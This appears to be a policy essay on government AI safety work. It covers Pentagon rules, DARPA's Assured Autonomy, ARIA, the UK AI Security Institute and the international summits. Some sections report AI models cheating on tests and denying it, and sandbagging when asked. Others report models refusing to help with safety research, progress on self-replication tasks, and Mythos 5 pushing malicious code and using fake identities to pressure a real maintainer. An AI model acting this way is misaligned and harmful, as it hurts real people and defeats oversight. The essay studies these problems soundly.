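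The memorandum's most specific requirement on control is that agencies ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. In January the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI developer, after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Officials understandably do not want a supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of a war. But the rule makes failures harder to handle, since the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault and would presumably have to persuade the government to act on it.

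Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries would manipulate weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces. Congress could put some of the directive's testing rules into law through a defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department could not then remove those rules by rewriting its own policy.

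### Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", but in 2012 nobody had a good way to get that confidence for software that learns. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started the Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to work on the problem. Existing safety standards were written for systems that a person was involved in operating and that stopped learning once in service. As an alternative, DARPA (2017) considered running an autonomous vehicle until its accident rate could be compared with that of human operators, but this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation was quicker but gave little confidence about rare disasters.

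DARPA's programme description, *Assured Autonomy*, calls the intended solution "continual assurance". Engineers make a provisional case for a system's safety when they design it, then keep monitoring and updating that case while the system operates. One of the test systems, an aircraft that used a camera and a learned component to steer along a taxiway, had a safety argument with four parts.

- **Specification.** Engineers state what the aircraft must do, for example stay within two metres of the centreline and never hit an obstacle. (The two metres are an illustration.)
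- **Tested operating conditions.** They establish how well the learned component meets the specification in a defined range of light, weather and runway markings, using simulation, mathematical analysis and real runs.
- **Run-time monitor.** Separate software checks whether the aircraft is still within those conditions. A smeared lens, for instance, means that the test results no longer apply.
- **Fallback.** When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler procedure takes over and steers around the obstacle or stops the aircraft.

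This design is attractive because nobody has to prove that the neural network is right about everything. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, an account of one team's work in this area, explains that engineers train such components because they can't write a correct algorithm for every situation, and that the training data can't cover every situation either. The monitor and the fallback are meant to handle the situations that training doesn't cover.

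A little arithmetic shows which part has to be best. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the aircraft leaves its tested conditions, and *e* the chance that it violates the specification while inside them. Let *m* be the share of departures that the monitor misses, and *f* the chance that the fallback fails when called. If every missed departure ends in a violation, the chance of a violation per run is

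(1 − *q*)*e* + *q*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Suppose that *q* and *m* are both 1 in 100, *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *e* is 1 in 100,000. There would then be about 12 violations in 100,000 runs, 10 of them from departures that the monitor missed. A perfect neural network would prevent only one of the 12, while halving the monitor's misses would prevent five. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common when the learned component is already good. The Tesla crashes fit it fairly well, since the glare detector was a monitor that missed departures and the fallback was a driver who got the warning too late or not at all.

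Boeing and its research partners tested their tools in a flight simulator and on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a monitor detected an obstacle during a live run and the aircraft went around it. When the researchers obscured the camera feed, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. HRL Laboratories tested an off-road military vehicle whose software sorted laser readings into ground and obstacles. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour strayed from a mathematical model. Other teams had an underwater vehicle inspect a structure on the seabed without a map.

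These results are real but modest. DARPA described successful demonstrations after 18 months of work but published no miss rate for the monitors, the number that matters most in the calculation above. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said the technology needed further work before deployment, including better coverage of hazards. Stopping works as a fallback for an aircraft on the ground, but it is risky for a car in fast traffic and impossible for an aircraft in flight.

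The programme produced public tools, and in May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees testing standards under Directive 3000.09, described the work on its website. DARPA's description of the programme doesn't include a total cost, but *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, a page by the contractor SRI, gives SRI's share as 2.02 million, presumably in dollars. Highnam (2021), then DARPA's acting director, listed the programme as an example of work on robustness within a $2 billion, five-year AI campaign, but most of that campaign was unrelated to safety.

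### When nobody can write the specification

DARPA wanted evidence that a system meets "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Engineers can state such goals for a taxiing aircraft. But suppose a health ministry asks a very capable AI agent to reduce hospital waiting times. The obvious specification is a lower average wait. The agent could achieve it by making referrals harder to get, so that sick people never join the list. If officials forbade that, the agent might instead favour patients whose treatment is quick.

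The first step has failed here, and the others can't make up for it. Tests would show waiting times falling, as specified. A monitor would detect nothing wrong, so the fallback would never start. The system would pass verification but fail validation. This can also happen to a glare detector, but after a crash everyone agrees on what the detector should have done. With the ministry's agent, people may disagree about that even when they know all the facts.

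Greater capability adds a second problem because some models already recognise when they are being tested and, unlike dirt on a lens, could react to it. The values of *e* and *m* that engineers measured in the laboratory may therefore be wrong in exactly the situations that matter.

Reliability engineering is still very useful because engineers can specify some things an agent must not do without specifying everything it should do. For example, they can prohibit it from contacting machines outside a given network, spending more than a set sum, or continuing to run after an operator withdraws its permissions. Engineers can test and monitor these limits, which would help contain an agent with bad goals. But an agent could stay within them and still do things nobody wanted. Alignment research addresses that problem and whether the limits would hold against a system more capable than the people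 who set them.

### Three later programmes

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) combined some of both kinds of work in one programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The $20 million call for proposals was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. The stated problem was how to guarantee, with high confidence, the safety of whole systems that contain learned components, including in situations their designers had not foreseen. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy, which was sensible because almost any machine-learning project could otherwise have qualified.

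NSF took proposals in two rounds, in 2023 and early 2024, and announced $10.9 million in grants from the first. Many of the projects, like DARPA's, were about robots, vehicles and other controlled machines. One Harvard project was titled *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*. Philanthropists who worry mainly about advanced AI and an agency with a long record of funding dependable software could both support these projects without agreeing on which danger was greater. The programme produces papers and methods, not certified systems, so its effect on safety in use is difficult to measure.

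Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled partly on DARPA, tried more ambitiously to apply the aircraft argument to advanced AI. It committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, joined as scientific director in 2024. In Dalrymple's plan, experts would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. A powerful AI system would then propose how to run the grid and prove that its proposal met the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof, and people would use only proposals that passed.

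Under this plan, nobody would need to trust the powerful system or know its goals, because a bad proposal would fail the check. But the proof is about a model of the grid, and the real grid may differ. The proof also depends on a specification. Engineers can probably write a decent one for keeping voltage within limits, and ARIA chose applications of roughly that sort, but nobody has shown how to write one for an agent that advises a government.

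In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the system. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that a specialised effort looked less necessary, so ARIA shifted its emphasis to the mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The change fits the programme's logic, since the checker is supposed to work regardless of who built the system it checks. It also moved the programme closer to ordinary software verification, which has uses that don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

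The Alignment Project is the only one of the four whose name refers to the control problem. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers. Its stated concern is that current methods for making AI systems act as their developers intend may fail as the systems become more capable. It offers computing time and grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields including machine learning, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The grants are too recent for the research to have shown much.

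Corporate money makes the fund larger, and it means that companies help pay for research on their own models. Grants to outside academics provide some protection against undue influence. A fund that depended entirely on the companies would be worse.

### What the sums show

| Programme | Announced money | Stated object | Source of the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assured Autonomy | No total in DARPA's description | Reliability of vehicles that learn | Public |
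| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Mostly reliability, with some work on advanced AI | Public and philanthropic |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Guarantees for advanced AI, now with more weight on general verification tools | Public |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Control of advanced AI | Public, philanthropic and corporate |

On a narrow count, only the Alignment Project's £27 million, some of it private, is devoted entirely to the control of advanced systems. Adding Safeguarded AI brings the total to £86 million, but the two sums may overlap because ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, also backs the Alignment Project. Announced funding for reliability is $20 million, also partly private, plus whatever DARPA spent.

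Governments almost certainly spend more on reliability than on control, although these figures suggest the opposite. The four programmes are not a representative sample, and two of them are on the list because they deal with advanced AI. More importantly, most spending on reliability isn't labelled "AI safety". When the Pentagon tests a drone under Directive 3000.09, the cost is part of buying the drone, and the same is true when a hospital checks a diagnostic program before using it. Control research isn't part of a purchase, so it tends to appear as a programme with its own name and budget.

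The count is better evidence of when governments began to pay for control research as such. DARPA's 2017 programme was about vehicles, NSF's 2023 programme left room for advanced AI, and the two British programmes have focused on it since 2024. This trend may become harder to follow in the United States, because the June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability together, subject to available funds, and sets no amount for any of them.

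## The United Kingdom: from national strategy to a security institute

In 2016 the British government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. By 2026 it employed scientists who tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers. Official language about the control problem changed several times over that decade. The institute that runs these tests has been through a change of government and a change of name, so Britain is a fairly good case for studying the effects of language alone.

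### The 2016 inquiry

The missing statement prompted the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to open an inquiry in March 2016. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out in October, the same month as the White House documents. The report's "Safety and Control" section opens with verification and validation.

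Like the American task force, several witnesses worried about systems that keep learning after release. Innovate UK, a government agency that funds new technology, wrote that "no clear paths exist" for verifying and validating them. The machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne blamed his colleagues for pursuing small gains at tasks such as classifying images and treating understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary.

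The MPs' main example of progress came from research on the control problem. Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruption. A kill switch isn't verification in the usual sense, since it is for stopping a system that may not meet its specification. By grouping it with verification, the committee treated near-term safety and control as a continuum, though probably without meaning to take a position.

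The committee had heard from people who worried about much more capable systems. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the Future of Humanity Institute and three like-minded organisations among those that submitted written evidence. The MPs quoted the institute's witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt, on why nobody could explain a Go-playing program's moves and on privacy in health care. They included a warning from Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing general AI as science fiction in their introduction, but left general AI out of their summary.

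The MPs recommended a standing commission on AI to identify principles and advise the government. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted Tania Mathias, the acting chair, as saying it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". Respondents to the White House had mostly taken the same view.

### The 2021 strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, from September 2021, is mainly about investment, adoption and the regulation of existing uses. The section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" comes near the end, on page 60, after technical standards and the public sector's use of AI. In it, the government says it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

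The British sentence was a stronger acknowledgement than the White House's 2016 statement that such concerns should have little impact on current policy. The commitments attached to it were modest. They still deferred action on long-term risks, but they assigned the Office for AI, then the policy unit responsible, to coordinate an assessment of those risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also monitor progress in AI more precisely and more quickly.

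Ministers also promised to work with the national security agencies to consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue". They would use existing powers over foreign investment to deal with a small number of worrying actors. British officials were therefore describing advanced AI as a security matter more than three years before they added "security" to the institute's name.

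### The turn in 2023

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The taskforce was meant to give Britain its own capability in these models and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable ones, so its original aims were at least as much about industry as about safety.

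That changed within months. In June ministers appointed a new chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". He recruited researchers to study the risks of the most advanced models. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Framing does seem to have mattered here, since ministers had already announced the money when its main use shifted from building national capability to testing for danger. But Hogarth's appointment and the rapid improvement of the models could explain the shift just as well as official wording could.

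In October the government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, for the international summit at Bletchley Park. It groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include bias, job losses and less reliable information. Misuse covers weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Loss of control includes both the passive and active kinds that Bengio later distinguished.

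The paper covered loss of control alongside harms that were already happening, without claiming that it was equally likely. It didn't explain how a minister should divide £100 million among the three groups.

In an annex setting out five scenarios for 2030, the UK government argued that a model's risks depend on its capabilities and how people use it, not on the breadth of tasks at which it matches people. Models could be "disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky without being an AGI". If that is right, the distance to general AI that the White House cited in 2016 is no longer a reason to wait, and officials have to find out what existing models can do.

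### What the institute tests

The institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It studies what advanced models can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. It cannot compel companies to submit models, so it depends on voluntary access. AISI concentrates on general-purpose models, while regulators oversee the reliability of products such as braking systems and hospital scanners.

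AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compiles results from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The results cover both misuse and control, and some tests are relevant to both.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 | Misuse |
| Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | Below human experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score in 2025 | Misuse |
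| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | Misuse |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 | Misuse and control |
| Tasks needed for self-replication | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 | Control |

Only the third row shows safeguards improving, but testers still bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined.

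Self-replication means a model creates copies of itself without anyone telling it to. To do this outside a laboratory, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get computing power, copy itself onto the new hardware and keep the copy running. The institute built simplified tasks for each stage, such as passing the identity checks for a financial service or buying time on a cloud computer. The figures in the table come from 11 of its 20 tasks.

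If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of escape. The real figure would probably be lower, because the models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and maintaining access, and a real attempt would also have to go undetected. It could be higher if a model could keep retrying. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

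The other control-related ability in the 2025 report is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Some models could do it when asked. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The lack of evidence for unprompted sandbagging is reassuring only to the extent that the search could have found it, and the institute's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

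By the end of 2025, the institute had found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving, but it had not found any model spontaneously trying to use the two it studied most closely. It distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, which people often overlook in public arguments about AI risk.

AISI's 2026 results were more worrying. In November 2025 its staff had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February they put the doubling time at 4.7 months. This raised the estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend.

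Testers also learned more about how models tend to behave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one study cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In another experiment, researchers used four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two models often refused to help with the research. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties people rely on to oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

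### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the institute in February 2025. His department announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, objected to the exclusion of bias from the security institute's work and feared that a wide range of harms would go unaddressed.

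The institute's output mostly supports Kyle. AISI's list of blog posts includes tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities from May 2024, and it was still publishing on all of these in 2026. A month after the renaming, it set out its approach to "misuse and loss of control". Its first post labelled "Control", about limiting the harm a misaligned agent could do, dates from April 2025. It later started the Alignment Project. But its research on crime also grew, with posts on fraud and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

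The institute has also continued its societal research since the renaming, studying whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter their users and disclose that they are AI. In one British survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. None of these subjects is an obvious security threat, which suggests that staff interpreted "security" broadly.

The critics still had a point about bias. If the government wanted to know whether frontier models treat some groups unfairly, it would now have to ask a different body, and ministers did not name one to take over the subject. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts on the list from before February 2025 is about bias or free speech. The list would not show research that was never started, but it suggests the institute may have given up little work that was under way.

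When the British government changed its institute's name from "safety" to "security", it dropped a documented present-day harm and kept loss of control, the most speculative of the three groups of risks in the 2023 paper. People sometimes describe such a move as a retreat from speculative dangers, which doesn't fit the British case. The new name had only a small effect on which experiments the institute's scientists ran.

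### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, an incident at the institute raised concerns about both near-term safety and long-term control. The institute was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, both common practices in such tests.

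AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations a total of 19 times. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

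Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 that used it. That is about one in five, compared with one in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply to one unusual set-up and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Testing errors partly explain the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. Nobody had thought it necessary to tell the agents not to use the internet to deceive people. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but security staff noticed it only on the 28th, through general monitoring not designed to detect it. They then stopped every run within an hour.

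Testing error doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation that treated the event as a failure of alignment as well as containment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

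In this case, a model behaved badly in the real world while reasoning that it was in a test, whereas the usual worry is that models that recognise a test will behave better than they would in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation, because otherwise almost any bad laboratory result could be excused.

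The incident was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since regaining control took an hour and little effort. It was at most a "deviation" on the scale Stix and colleagues propose. But for about three days nobody oversaw what these agents did on the open internet. The institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

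Its remedies were tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These are ordinary engineering precautions, but they also limit what a badly aligned agent can do. That is good evidence for the continuum view, at least for models of this capability. The findings on weakening oversight are a reason to doubt that the same remedies will be enough later.

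### A law promised and not passed

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

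The MPs identified ten gaps. The state has no statutory right to examine models before release and no adequate power to restrict or halt their deployment. Companies don't have to report incidents, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims. Controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally are insufficient. The committee pointed out that AISI is "not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

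Most of these gaps matter whether the danger is a faulty product, a criminal user or a system that evades oversight. A duty to report incidents would help with all three. The July incident shows the gap. The institute published its own mistake voluntarily, but if the same thing had happened inside a company, ministers would have had to rely on the company to tell them. One group of MPs had thought it too soon for sector-wide rules, but ten years later another group concluded that voluntary arrangements were not enough.

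In September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explained that the institute would contribute expertise to this effort and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described frontier AI as "a question of national security" and of democratic power in a speech that Woollacott covered in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

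In October the government also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would partly fill the gap in access. A cybersecurity law suits a government that has adopted the security frame, but whether ministers would use the power to test for loss of control would depend on how they interpreted it.

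Then on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed there. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

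His argument has some force against a requirement that would delay releases in Britain alone, since a company could launch elsewhere. It is weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would burden companies little and wouldn't delay releases. It is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers distinguish between a power they may choose to use and a test every company must pass.

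## The international summits and the scientific report they commissioned

If Jonathan Reynolds was right that no one country could pass a law on testing frontier models, countries would have to agree on rules together. They have had four chances to do so at summits since 2023. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was called the AI Safety Summit. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, governments adopted a declaration that does not contain the word "safety". The early summits did lead to a scientific report and a network of testing institutes.

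### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the first summit text in November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged risks from AI already in use in housing, health and justice. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content among the problems, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them. They also saw substantial risks in frontier AI, both from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

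The governments called both present harms and frontier risks urgent, but made a plan only for frontier risks. For present harms, they welcomed the work that existing international bodies were doing. For frontier risks, they adopted an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding and developing policies in each country, with safety tests and more public-sector expertise. The agenda did not oblige any government to pass a law. It also treated misuse and control together, so a government could follow it by testing whether models help people make weapons, without studying control.

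Leaders and ministers agreed three more texts in Seoul in May 2024, which appear together in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not mention loss of control. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement that described loss of control in more detail than any other summit text. They recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission. They also wrote of the need to prevent "misalignment".

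The ministers planned to work with companies and academics to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This plan was the closest any summit came to a commitment on control with a deadline. As a hypothetical example, governments could set a threshold score on tests of self-replication and require the developer of any model that exceeded it to show that the model could not access its own weights.

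The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to say when the chance of a model undermining control would be high enough to justify mandatory measures.

### Two refusals in Paris

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. In the final statement, governments credited the two earlier summits with advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but wrote nothing about control or alignment. They promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. They also noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

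About 60 governments, including China's, signed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The United States gave no official explanation, but Vice President JD Vance attacked "hand-wringing about safety" and overly precautionary regulation in his speech. Britain complained that the text did too little. Answering a question from the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security".

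Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, was more generous and suggested that the refusal could show a willingness to defend Bletchley's legacy.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later counts against that reading, because that declaration was no clearer about governance and contained hardly more about security. The United States had also refused to endorse the Paris text and then endorsed the New Delhi one. Britain may have followed Washington both times, though nothing in the minister's letter indicates this.

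### New Delhi, and Geneva next

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "control" or "alignment".

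The passage closest to near-term safety is on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". In it, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of technical tools and benchmarks. Bias and privacy are no longer mentioned either. The only drawbacks of AI that governments acknowledged were its demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, though a reference to retraining workers may imply another.

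| Text | Backers | Control | Present harms | What governments undertook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Named, in one phrase | Bias, privacy, deceptive content and others | Shared evidence and national policies on frontier risk |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Named, with specific behaviours | Privacy, energy use, "adverse impacts" generally | To seek risk thresholds before Paris and share test methods |
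| Paris, 2025 | About 60 governments | Absent | Information integrity, energy use | Further cooperation |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Absent | Energy and resource use | To "take note" of voluntary schemes |

The most specific text on control came from one of the smaller groups. China joined at Bletchley but is not among the ministers listed at Seoul. A text that more governments must accept will probably be vaguer, but four texts are too few to prove this, and the political climate also changed over the same period.

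The host's priorities also mattered. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as widening the agenda from frontier risks to economic development and inclusion. There is a good case for doing so, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For a health ministry that can't afford computing power, getting access to it is a more immediate problem than the risk of a model copying itself.

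But the host government did show some concern for safety. In a foreword to the scientific report, published the same month, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, endorsed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. The declaration includes neither. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already had the final wording on security, so negotiators did not remove a stronger passage at the summit. They may have removed one earlier, since the draft was itself a revision. My best guess is that the organisers wanted a long list of endorsers and wrote a text that would get it, as is common in diplomacy.

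The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and set aside nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). There is no agreed text yet, but the government wants to highlight international law and fundamental rights. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, spoke for about 40 countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). If those priorities last, the Geneva summit's text may cover present harms again but still leave out the control problem.

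### The G7 took the same path

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the code as mostly about reducing risk. Its measures included testing for biological threats, investing in security and safety research, and evaluating the risk of models that replicate themselves. It also covered misinformation and respect for intellectual property, so it addressed both present harms and control.

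In June 2025 the same group issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, which, as Kraus points out, never uses the word "safety". The leaders promised to spread AI to small businesses and meet its demand for energy. Their main worries were that AI would strain power grids and that some people would be excluded from its benefits.

Kraus attributes much of this retreat to the Trump administration, which distrusted multilateral agreements and resented foreign rules for American technology companies. Some Republicans also suspected that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The code of conduct gave them some grounds for this suspicion, since it touched on misinformation, diversity and climate change.

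France changed course before the American election, so the election can't explain everything. In 2022 France had proposed extending the EU's planned AI law to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former government minister, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral". Kraus therefore also cites industry lobbying, fear of falling behind the United States and China, and growing evidence that AI was profitable and militarily useful.

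He sees one advantage in waiting. A rule that requires a single round of tests before release assumes that a model has finished learning by then, and future models may not have. But he worries that governments will lack institutions and trust when they need them, since agreements among countries can take years.

### The explanation after another year

Nearly all the causes Kraus gives for the retreat were still present in 2026, so if he is right, it should have continued, as it did in New Delhi. Britain's decision in December not to require independent tests also fits his account, particularly since Reynolds defended it by citing American and Chinese dominance.

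Other events fit less well. In June the same US administration that had scorned talk of safety ordered its national-security agencies to use AI that was reliable and controllable. It later held talks with China about AI. Britain sought powers to inspect foreign AI companies, and participants from more than 170 countries joined a UN dialogue on AI governance.

Kraus's causes seem to explain why governments avoided public, shared commitments that might restrain their own companies, rather than a general loss of interest in risk. They apply much less to a defence ministry's purchasing rules or to private talks with a rival, where officials can pursue control without giving foreign regulators any influence. This would also explain why bias fared worse than control. The American administration objected to bias as a topic on political grounds, while control could be recast as a security problem.

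A simpler explanation for the renewed interest is that AI systems became much more capable in 2026 and officials noticed. Both explanations could be true, and the summit texts are not enough to distinguish between them.

### A report that governments can't edit

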